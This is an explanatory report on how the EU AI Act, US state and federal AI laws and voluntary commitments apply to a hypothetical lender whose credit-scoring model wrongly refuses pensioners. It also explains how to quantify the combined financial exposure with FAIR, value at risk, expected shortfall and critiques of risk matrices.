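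The Act does not require providers or deployers to buy insurance or set money aside for losses. Its only insurance requirement applies to the outside bodies that assess other companies' systems, which normally need liability insurance for that work. The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for some harm but doesn't require them to insure against it either. A small provider could therefore meet every requirement in the AI Act and still be unable to pay a large claim against it.

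The Act also does not give victims a right to compensation. The retired teacher can complain to an authority, but she has to claim money under other laws.

### Where banks can use their existing rules

Banks already have to follow detailed EU rules on internal governance, and the Act lets them reuse some of that work:

| Duty under the Act | Can a bank rely on its existing governance? |
|---|---|
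| Quality management, as provider | Mostly, but not for risk management, monitoring after launch or incident reporting |
| Risk management under Article 9 | It can combine the procedures, but must still meet all of Article 9 |
| Monitoring after launch, as provider | It can build this into existing systems if they protect people equally well |
| Monitoring in use, as deployer | Yes |
| Keeping logs | It keeps them with its other regulatory records |
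| Data, accuracy and human oversight | No |
| Conformity assessment, impact assessment and explanations | No |

A bank that deploys an AI system automatically meets the duty to monitor it if the bank follows its financial governance rules. The European Commission's text limits this exemption to "the monitoring obligation", so the bank must apparently still suspend a dangerous system and report serious incidents.

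A bank that builds its own model gains less from this exemption than one that buys a model, because it also has the provider's duty to monitor the model after launch. A non-bank lender might not gain anything, because the exemption is for financial institutions with internal governance duties under EU financial services law, and such a lender may not have those duties.

The limits make sense because the two sets of rules protect different interests. A bank can have an excellent process for predicting defaults and never check whether it refuses pensioners who would have repaid. Similarly, an outage report under DORA, the EU's law on financial firms' technology, won't contain an assessment of discrimination. A bank can still avoid duplicate work, for example by adding a check of refusals by age to the tests its model validators already run.

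### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable are classed as having systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must test them (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. They can use a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", so signing one does not create a presumption of compliance. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Commission may evaluate the models, request information and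 corrective measures, and impose sanctions. A lender that rents such a model for its chatbot doesn't take on these duties, but it remains responsible for how it uses the model.

### Whether the delay was justified

The main argument for postponing the high-risk duties was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without one, the lender has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate", and may learn years later that an authority disagrees. The European Parliament and Council added that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies.

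The argument is partly convincing, especially for small companies that can't afford to redo their documentation when a standard arrives. But standards were always optional, and the lender doesn't need one to count incomes of zero. A shorter delay for only the duties that depend most on standards, such as conformity assessment, would have been easier to defend than a delay for all of them. The EU could have required lenders to tell applicants about their use of AI without waiting for the standards.

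The delay harms people such as the refused pensioners. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, warns in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions when the algorithm is obscure. BEUC was arguing for strong explanations, not specifically against the delay, but the problem lasts longer if the duties start later.

In the meantime, the GDPR and national anti-discrimination laws give these people some protection. The Consumer Credit Directive also bans discrimination and lets borrowers ask for a human review of an automated credit assessment. But most of these rights help only people who suspect a mistake and ask about it, whereas the postponed duties would require lenders to look for mistakes themselves.

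The final law fixes the dates when the duties start, whether or not the standards are ready. According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, the Commission had proposed instead to start the duties once standards were available, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the duties won't start sooner if standards are ready early, and late standards could lead to calls for another delay. Some official help will also arrive close to the deadline, including the Commission's template for monitoring plans, which isn't due until September 2027.

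The exemption for older systems means the 16-month delay can have lasting effects. Under the original timetable, a hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply with the high-risk rules from its first day. Now it can stay exempt for as long as its design remains essentially the same. Companies that want to avoid the rules therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027, while guidance on making their systems safe is most limited.

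## What US AI laws require, sorted by dimension

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, but several states have passed AI laws. Some cover decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, and apply to ordinary companies like the hypothetical lender. Others cover frontier developers, the few companies that develop the most capable models. A company that only rents such a model has no duties under the laws for frontier developers.

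### Colorado's 2024 Act and its replacement

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad AI law. Governor Jared Polis signed it but warned that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). After industry pressure and a lawsuit, the state repealed the law in May 2026, about six weeks before it was due to take effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027.

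| | 2024 Act (repealed) | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, notices, and reports of any discrimination to the attorney general | Notice, explanation, correction of wrong data, and human review |
| Operational | A risk management programme and impact assessments | Records for three years, and trained staff for the reviews |
| Financial | Penalties, with a defence for companies that fixed violations and followed a recognised framework | Penalties, shared fault for discrimination, and a ban on some indemnities |

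The operational row changed the most. The first law would have required a lender to look for discrimination in its model, while the second requires it to tell people about the model and respond if they object. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the second law's approach to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the federal law that lets people see and dispute their credit reports.

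The new law requires less but covers more companies. It removes the old exemptions for banks and credit unions, and it applies whenever a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. Goodwin thinks this test is probably easier to meet than the "substantial factor" test in the 2024 Act.

### What the lender would have to do in Colorado

Suppose the lender's model stops reading pensions in 2027. In the EU the lender has the duties of both roles, but in Colorado it is only a deployer, because the state's definition of "developer" leaves out companies that build a system for their own use and don't make it available to anyone else.

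The lender must first tell applicants that it uses automated decision-making. A prominent notice near the application form is enough. If it rejects an applicant, it must send them, within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the model's role. It must also explain their rights and how to request more information.

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires US lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Colorado accepts the federal notice containing those reasons if it also includes what the state requires, so a lender might need to add only a few sentences.

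The attorney general's draft rules from August 2026 would require the main reasons to be given in some detail. A general reference to "internal standards or policies" would not be enough, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog. If the retired teacher lived in Denver, a letter saying the lender had recorded no income for her would let her ask for a correction.

She can correct the income but not the score, because the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores. To get a new decision, she needs human review. The reviewer must have the authority to override the refusal, and must look at the primary evidence rather than simply accept the model's output. The draft rules would also forbid the reviewer from using automated decision-making in the review.

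The lender has to offer a review only where that is "commercially reasonable". It normally refuses 8,000 of its 20,000 applicants a month. If a tenth of those refused live in Colorado and a quarter of that group ask for a review, its staff would have 200 extra cases a month. They can assess 5,000 applications by hand, so the lender would struggle to argue that 200 is too many.

It must also keep records for at least three years after each decision, compared with six months for a deployer's logs under the EU AI Act.

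### Penalties, shared fault and void indemnities

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If a violation can be fixed, the lender normally gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can sue. It loses that chance if it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the provision expires in 2030.

A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the victim is 60 or older. If the lender sent no explanation to 200 refused pensioners, the maximum would be $10 million, compared with $4 million at the standard limit. A court would probably impose far less.

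The wrongful refusals themselves don't violate SB 26-189. The Act gives applicants no new right to sue, so they still have to rely on discrimination and other laws. Following the Act isn't a defence to those claims, so the lender could send every notice on time and still lose a discrimination case.

The Act affects who pays damages in a claim under Colorado's discrimination laws, because the court divides fault between developer and deployer. Suppose an employer in Denver buys a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects older applicants, and the court sets damages at $1 million and finds the developer 70% at fault. The developer pays $700,000 and the employer pays $300,000. A developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to, so an employer that used a scheduling tool to rank applicants could have to pay all the damages.

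The Act voids indemnities that would make the vendor or the customer pay for the other's discrimination, but it still allows insurance. This probably hurts vendors more than customers, because vendors often ask customers in their contracts to indemnify them, while the large model developers already exclude employment discrimination from the indemnities they give. It isn't clear whether a cap on the vendor's liability is void too, since the Act also covers clauses that have "the effect of" an indemnity.

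### The unfinished rules

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* invited comments until 26 October, which left about two months to finish the rules.

The main dispute is over when a model "materially influences" a human decision. The revised draft of 6 October presumes influence if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and made a decision consistent with it. The company can rebut this presumption by showing, for instance, that its employee independently reviewed substantial other information.

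In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A loan officer who reads the whole file and happens to agree with an accurate model would trigger it. The objection is fair, but without the presumption a company could escape the law by having somebody click "approve" on every score. The company also holds the evidence of what its loan officer read, so it makes sense for the company to produce it.

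The draft would also require companies to name the sources of the data they used. Crenshaw calls this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and wants them to disclose only categories, such as public records. The lender has its own reason to prefer names, since somebody might notice the faulty feed sooner if several refusal letters listed the same supplier as the source of the applicant's income data.

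In a letter with the revised draft, the attorney general's department promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules.

### The court challenge

Companies may get extra time anyway. On 9 April 2026, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block the 2024 Act, and the federal government joined its side two weeks later. They argued, among other things, that the law itself caused discrimination, because it required companies to watch for unequal results between groups and adjust their systems to remove them, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

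On 27 April the court barred the attorney general from starting any enforcement or investigation under the 2024 Act or its replacement. According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the bar covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the law. xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. By mid-November the docket listed no such request.

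If Colorado adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January to file, and the court will then need time to decide. So unless the court changes its order, the attorney general won't be able to pursue the lender, then or later, for any notices it misses in January. The order doesn't stop applicants from suing under other laws, so the lender should still start on time.

xAI's case is weaker against the replacement, which has no duty to prevent unequal results and no exemption for diversity. It could instead argue that compulsory notices violate free speech. xAI has already made a free speech argument against a Californian law on disclosing training data. The district court refused to block that law, but an appeal is pending, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* warns that the case could still weaken transparency laws across the country.

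### California's rules on automated decisions

California's new rules also take effect on 1 January 2027, as part of its consumer privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them with Colorado's:

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those with revenue above about $28 million, or that handle or sell a lot of personal data | Any size, including nonprofits |
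| Role of the system | It substantially replaces human decision-making | It materially influences the decision |
| Before the decision | A detailed notice, including how the system works | A short public notice |
| The person's options | An opt-out, or an appeal to a human | Correction of wrong data, and human review |

If the lender has a loan officer who understands the scores, reviews the other information and can change the result, the model falls outside California's rules but may still fall within Colorado's.

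California still requires a company to assess the privacy risks before it uses an automated decision-making system for a significant decision, an operational duty that Colorado dropped. The company has until the end of 2027 to assess systems it was already using before 2026.

The lender might escape most of this even if it made loans in California, because the state's privacy law largely exempts information that federal financial privacy law already covers, including most of what applicants give a lender. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's Act applies to various kinds of data that California's rules exempt, and therefore expects Colorado to influence AI policy more widely.

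### The Texas defence for following a framework

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. Fines run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company can fix, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it can't.

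A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation, for example through testing or an internal review, and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework. For a credit-scoring model, which isn't generative, NIST's main framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would fit better.

This gives companies a reason to look for their own faults. But NIST's framework sets no threshold for compliance, so nobody knows exactly what counts as substantial compliance. A company that relies on the defence should keep dated test results and records of how it responded to them.

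The defence would be of little use to the lender. Its pension fault was an accident, so the lender wouldn't have broken the Texas law, and the Texas defence wouldn't apply if pensioners sued under federal law. Colorado's 2024 Act had a more useful version because it also let a company use a NIST-based programme as evidence of reasonable care, and a company can easily breach a duty of care by accident. That protection was removed along with the duty.

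### State laws for frontier developers

The frontier laws deal with much larger harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Two thousand wrongful loan refusals would not meet that definition. The law covers dangers such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

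New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that the state has opened registration for developers. The two laws compare like this:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million that trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
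| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is broadly similar, but it adds independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

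The main operational duty is to write a framework explaining how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its models from theft. The legal duties are to publish the framework, report incidents and, in California, avoid punishing employees who raise concerns. A developer operating in all three states would probably adopt New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and California's 24-hour deadline for emergencies.

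The financial provisions are limited. A $1 million fine would equal about 15 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. By comparison, the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Neither California nor New York requires developers to carry insurance or set money aside, even though the incidents their laws address could cost over $1 billion.

### The White House Accord

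The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

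Companies already have a similar arrangement for their accounts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers of listed companies to assess their financial reporting controls every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor tests those controls too. If two people must approve every payment above $100,000, the auditor can pick 25 such payments and look for both signatures. An AI auditor could likewise check whether two people approved each time a company gave an unreleased model internet access.

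Financial auditors work to detailed public standards, and a federal board inspects their work. AI companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may have to agree on the terms of the audit before those standards are set. A chief executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no penalty of its own, though a company that falsely told investors it had kept its commitments could still face a claim for misleading them.

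Like an ISO certificate, an audit of controls could show that a company always runs its safety tests, but not whether those tests would catch a dangerous model.

### Federal bills and attempts to override state law

Congress has several stricter proposals but has passed none of them. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

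- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways the developers didn't intend.

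The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would change the financial dimension most, because it could let victims claim far more than any state fine. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

Some politicians want to override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing them. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to challenge such laws. The National Law Review describes the Colorado case as the first time the federal government tried to strike one down under that order. In July 2026, the administration made a further proposal against state AI laws that it considers ideological. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal singled out Colorado's 2024 Act, which the state had already repealed.

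An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress or the courts, and the courts have not always sided with it. For example, the Justice Department backed xAI against a Minnesota law on apps that create fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*), but a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continues (MPR News, 2026, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*). A company that delays complying with state law because Washington might override it is therefore taking a considerable risk.

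### Whether disclosure is enough

Colorado's change in approach raises the question of whether a law should require companies to disclose what their systems do or to manage the risks.

Supporters of disclosure say it is cheaper and clearer. A compliance officer can check whether a letter went out within 30 days, but can't be sure a court will agree the company took "reasonable care". Goodwin adds that companies gain flexibility in how they organise their testing. The Justice Department argues that a duty to prevent unequal results, unlike a duty to explain decisions, pushes companies to treat people differently by race or sex.

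Disclosure has costs too. Seyfarth, a law firm, expects that tracing the data behind each decision may require new vendor commitments and internal records. The Chamber of Commerce complains that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost, so it is hard to say how much cheaper the new approach is.

Those who prefer duties to manage risk answer that an explanation comes after the harm. If the retired teacher needed the loan for a broken boiler, she could spend two months without heat before a review succeeded. Many people never reply to such letters. A refused applicant also can't compare her case with thousands of others, as the lender can. EPIC and two other consumer groups urged Colorado in October to strengthen its rules.

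Disclosure works well for the invented lender's mistake, because anyone with a pension would see that "no recorded income" is wrong. At Earnest, the alleged problem was that using the average default rate at an applicant's college put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. That rate can be accurate, so an applicant would have nothing to correct, and her letter wouldn't tell her about the disadvantage. Someone has to compare the groups to find it, and SB 26-189 doesn't require anyone to do that.

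Goodwin expects many companies to keep testing, because they can no longer pass discrimination claims to each other by contract and will want proof that they took care. That seems likely for large companies with good lawyers, but a small lender that has never faced a claim may well send the letters and do no testing. A narrower duty to compare refusal rates between groups every few months would have cost much less than the 2024 Act and would have dealt with the most serious gap, although the Justice Department would presumably object to that too.

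States have mixed the two approaches for frontier developers. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow the framework that the developer itself published, but it doesn't prescribe how safe a model must be. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, which doesn't make anyone safer. Publication discourages this a little, because customers and journalists can compare companies' promises.

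## How to put a number on the combined exposure

EU and US laws set maximum fines for AI failures, but a company must work out the total cost of a failure itself. The hypothetical lender needs that figure to decide how much to spend on monitoring, buy in insurance and keep in cash. The usual method is to describe a risk scenario, estimate how often it will happen and what it will cost each time, and multiply the two.

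### How FAIR divides up a loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) applies this method to cyber risk, and companies can use it for other risks too. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call it the most mature attempt to calculate cyber risk in the way actuaries calculate insurance risk. Its basic formula is:

Yearly loss = loss events per year × loss per event

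The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, the standard that defines FAIR's terms, splits each part further. The number of loss events depends on how often something threatens the system and what share of those threats get past the controls. If a supplier changes its data format four times a year and the lender's checks catch three of the changes, the lender has one loss event a year.

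The loss per event has two parts. Primary losses come directly from the event and are mainly lost work and the cost of response and replacement. Secondary losses come from other people's reactions, such as a regulator's fine, an applicant's claim or customers leaving. The analyst estimates the chance of such a reaction and its cost. FAIR includes damage to reputation, which the Basel definition of operational risk leaves out.

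FAIR counts only the organisation's losses. It classes applicants as "secondary stakeholders", and harm to them affects the result mainly if they react, so the lender still needs its separate entry for that harm.

### Enríquez's example, worked by hand

Enríquez uses FAIR to estimate the financial cost of the attack in which criminals make a selection system favour men. Each input has a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. Its mean gives the most likely value four times the weight of each of the other two: (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) ÷ 6.

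| Input | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5.17 |
| Lost work per event | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,167 |
| Chance that fines or claims follow | 60% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Fines and claims, if they follow | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 | $8,333 |

An average event costs $4,167 plus 80% of $8,333, or about $10,833. Multiplying by 5.17 events gives about $56,000 a year.

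That calculation assumes every attempt succeeds. Enríquez also includes ranges for the attackers' capability (20% to 80%) and the strength of the controls (10% to 30%), but they overlap so little that the example company's controls stop almost no attempts. If better controls stopped half the attempts, the company's expected loss would fall to about $28,000.

Enríquez's own figure, $55,884, comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the year's loss, and repeats this 1,000 times. The simulation adds little to the hand calculation of the average, but it shows how much the loss could vary, from below $30,743 in a tenth of the runs to above $87,879 in another tenth.

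### A value at risk that is too low

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a company has a stated probability of not exceeding over a given period. If a company's 95% VaR for a year is $1 million, it has a 5% chance of losing more than that.

Enríquez reports a 95% VaR of $81,589, but this figure is at roughly the 86th percentile of the simulated years. Enríquez considered the results unstable near their limits, so the calculation removes the lowest and highest tenths and takes the 95th percentile of the rest (10% + 95% of 80% = 86%). The company would therefore lose more than $81,589 in about one year in seven, not one year in twenty. The ordinary 95% VaR must be above $87,879, because 10% of the simulated years cost more than that. A rough calculation from the same inputs puts it at around $95,000.

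Cutting off the worst tenth of simulated years removes the ones a company most needs to prepare for. If the extremes are unstable, running more simulations is better and usually takes only seconds. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) describes a FAIR simulation with 10,000 runs, based on the 2023 cyberattack on the casino company MGM Resorts. The simulation gives an average yearly loss of $92.58 million and a 95% VaR of $122.03 million, and the paper does not mention removing the worst results.

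### The lender's figures

In this example, which uses invented figures, the lender has a 10% chance each year of a serious failure in its scoring model. A failure costs $1.5 million in repairs and manual work, and another $2 million in credit losses because the faulty model also approves some people who don't repay. If the model fails, there is a 30% chance of a further $10 million in fines, claims and lawyers' fees.

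The third column below uses these inputs. In the fourth, the legal loss is an unrelated event with the same overall chance of 3% a year (30% of 10%).

| What happens in a year | Loss | Probability if the legal loss follows from a failure | Probability if the two are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 90% | 87.3% |
| Failure only | $3.5 million | 7% | 9.7% |
| Legal loss only | $10 million | 0% | 2.7% |
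| Both | $13.5 million | 3% | 0.3% |
| **Expected loss** | | **$0.65 million** | **$0.65 million** |
| **99% VaR** | | **$13.5 million** | **$10 million** |

The expected loss is $0.65 million a year, averaged over many years (7% of $3.5 million plus 3% of $13.5 million). It is useful for comparing the costs of different controls, but no single year will cost the lender that amount.

We find the 99% VaR by adding up the probabilities, starting with the smallest loss, until the total reaches 99%. In the third column, the loss is $3.5 million or less in only 97% of years, so the 99% VaR is $13.5 million.

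The board should see the whole table, because with so few possible outcomes, a small change in an estimate can change the VaR a lot. If the lender's lawyers put the chance of a legal loss after a failure at 9% instead of 30%, the $13.5 million loss would happen in only 0.9% of years. The 99% VaR would drop to $3.5 million, although the worst case would be just as bad.

VaR also doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. The lender's 95% VaR is $3.5 million, but its losses in the worst 5% of years average $9.5 million, a figure called the expected shortfall. The Basel Committee chose expected shortfall to replace VaR in its rules for banks' trading risks, partly to capture "tail risk", according to The Philippine Star's *Basel issues revised minimum capital requirements* (2016).

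A lender deciding whether to use AI at all should also subtract the losses it would have without AI, since loan officers make mistakes too. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (Huwyler, 2025) recommends comparing a company's expected loss before and after it adopts AI. If the lender's expected loss is $650,000 a year with the model, and errors in manual decisions would cost it $400,000 a year, the model adds $250,000 to its expected loss.

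### Why departments can't estimate their losses separately

The mistake in the fourth column of the lender's table is easy to make. The operations team correctly estimates a 10% chance of losing $3.5 million, and the legal team a 3% chance of losing $10 million. If the finance team then treats the two losses as unrelated, it gets the right expected loss but a 99% VaR that is $3.5 million too low. It would expect both losses in the same year about once in 333 years instead of once in 33.

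FAIR can avoid this mistake because it makes secondary losses depend on a primary loss. But The Open Group assumes that FAIR's risk factors are independent. Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Modelling the dependencies takes a lot of work, though, because even ten inputs form 45 pairs.

If the lender doesn't know how closely two events are connected, it can still set limits on the chance that both happen. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to use, applies the standard result that two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. With a 10% chance of failure and a 3% chance of a legal loss, the chance of both is therefore between 0% and 3%. The lender's 99% VaR is $10 million at 0% and $13.5 million at 3%, so it could plan for the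 higher figure.

When several systems can fail from the same cause, it can help to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends these networks for AI because they make a model's assumptions visible. The lender could use one if its credit scores and fraud checks relied on the same income data. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that researchers have combined FAIR with Bayesian networks. For a single scenario, a four-row table is enough.

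### Separating failure, harm and severity

A wrong credit score does no harm if a loan officer notices it in time. In February 2026, Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, proposed a model that takes this into account:

Expected loss per decision = chance of failure × chance of harm given failure × average cost of harm

The middle term depends on how automated the system is. In an invented example, a financial institution handles 1,000 credit applications a month:

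| | Highly automated | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 3% | 3% |
| Chance of harm given failure | 85% | 15% |
| Average cost of harm | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per decision | $1,275 | $225 |
| Expected loss per month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

Human review costs $100,000 a month and saves $1.05 million, assuming that each of the 21 harmful decisions it prevents would have cost $50,000. Review pays for itself only if each decision would have cost the institution more than about $4,800, and many errors cost much less, such as the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay Moffatt. Review might still be right for the applicants' sake, but this formula wouldn't justify it if severity covered only the institution's own losses.

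The model's main advantage is that a company can measure the middle term, the chance of harm given failure. Under Srivastava and Sah's assumptions, this equals the chance that a person or system acts on the faulty output. The lender could slip 100 deliberately wrong scores into its loan officers' ordinary work and count how many they accept. If they accept 40, it should use 40% in the formula, even if its documented review process suggests a lower rate.

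In the formula, halving the chance of failure reduces the expected loss by as much as halving the chance of harm, so the better investment is whichever costs less. Srivastava and Sah also argue that organisations spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight, but the formula doesn't prove this.

The paper's use of a real case is less convincing. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. The paper assumes a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance of harm given failure, and calculates that the chance of failure was about 98%. But the formula gives an average loss over many decisions, so it can't show how likely a failure was from a single loss.

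The formula also counts harm only when the system fails. Earnest's lending model may have worked as designed, in which case the formula would give an expected loss of zero. Srivastava corrected this in November 2026 by calculating harm from intended behaviour and from misuse separately. Neither version has been tested empirically yet.

### What is wrong with risk matrices

Many companies avoid these calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid that combines a rating for likelihood with a rating for severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%.

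Suppose a company scores likelihood as 2 if the yearly chance is between 5% and 20%, and as 3 if it is higher. It scores severity as 2 for losses between $100,000 and $1 million, and as 3 for larger ones. It then multiplies the scores:

| Risk | Yearly chance | Average loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot quotes wrong prices | 25% | $120,000 | 3 × 2 = 6 | $30,000 |
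| A hiring tool rejects qualified applicants | 18% | $900,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | $162,000 |
| The lender's scoring model fails | 10% | $6.5 million | 2 × 3 = 6 | $650,000 |

The chatbot gets the same score as the scoring model, although its expected loss is less than a twentieth as large. It also ranks above the hiring tool, whose expected loss is more than five times the chatbot's.

Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random, when frequent risks cause small losses and rare ones cause large losses. This pattern is probably common in AI. Chatbots make small mistakes every day, while a serious failure in a scoring model is rare and costs millions.

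*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with matrices, and Krisper wants organisations to stop using them. Cox concludes more mildly that organisations should use them with caution and explain the judgments behind them. Cox's advice seems reasonable for a first meeting, where a matrix can help people decide which risks to discuss, but not for setting a budget.

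### Whether there is enough data

The main objection to putting numbers on AI risk is that most of them are guesses. Insurers have little loss data, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that systematic claims histories for AI agents don't exist yet. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, add that public records of AI incidents are selective, often omit what the AI did, and give inconsistent accounts of the damage. Their paper is about catastrophic misuse, but a company using the same kinds of records would have similar problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also warns that AI is changing so fast that insurers' loss tables will quickly go out of date.

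Banks have struggled to measure operational risk even with much better records than exist for AI failures. Some used their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational losses, but in 2016 the Basel Committee proposed scrapping this approach. It said the models were complex and their results hard to compare, according to Euromoney's *What is operational risk and how was it addressed?*. Peters (2016) and two co-authors wanted to keep the banks' models, arguing that the proposed standard formula was unstable and insensitive to risk. A lender with one AI model and no record of past failures is unlikely to produce a more precise estimate than a large bank.

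Testing helps estimate some inputs but not others. Srivastava calculates that 299 independent trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The lender could run 299 test applications in an afternoon. But to estimate the yearly chance of a serious failure, it would have to observe the model for years, and even 29 years without one would give the same confidence only that the chance is below about 10%.

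The best reply to the objection is that a company has to guess anyway. A lender that spends nothing on monitoring has assumed the risk is small, and one that rates the risk "medium" has made a guess that is hard to check. Jackson and colleagues argue that building a risk model is useful even before anyone has all the numbers, because it reveals assumptions and missing evidence.

Ranges make this easier. Suppose the lender's engineers put the yearly chance of failure between 5% and 20%, and its lawyers put the chance of a legal loss after a failure between 10% and 50%. With the same costs as before, the expected loss is somewhere between $225,000 and $1.7 million. That range is very wide, but it may be enough to make a decision.

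For example, the lender could spend $200,000 a year on monitoring that would halve the chance of failure. If the chance of a legal loss after a failure is 30%, the monitoring pays for itself as long as the yearly chance of failure is above about 6%. Over the lawyers' whole range, this threshold stays between about 5% and 9%. The board can therefore ask the engineers whether the yearly chance of failure is likely to be above 9%, without having to agree that it is exactly 10%. To answer, the engineers can check how often the data supplier has changed its format.

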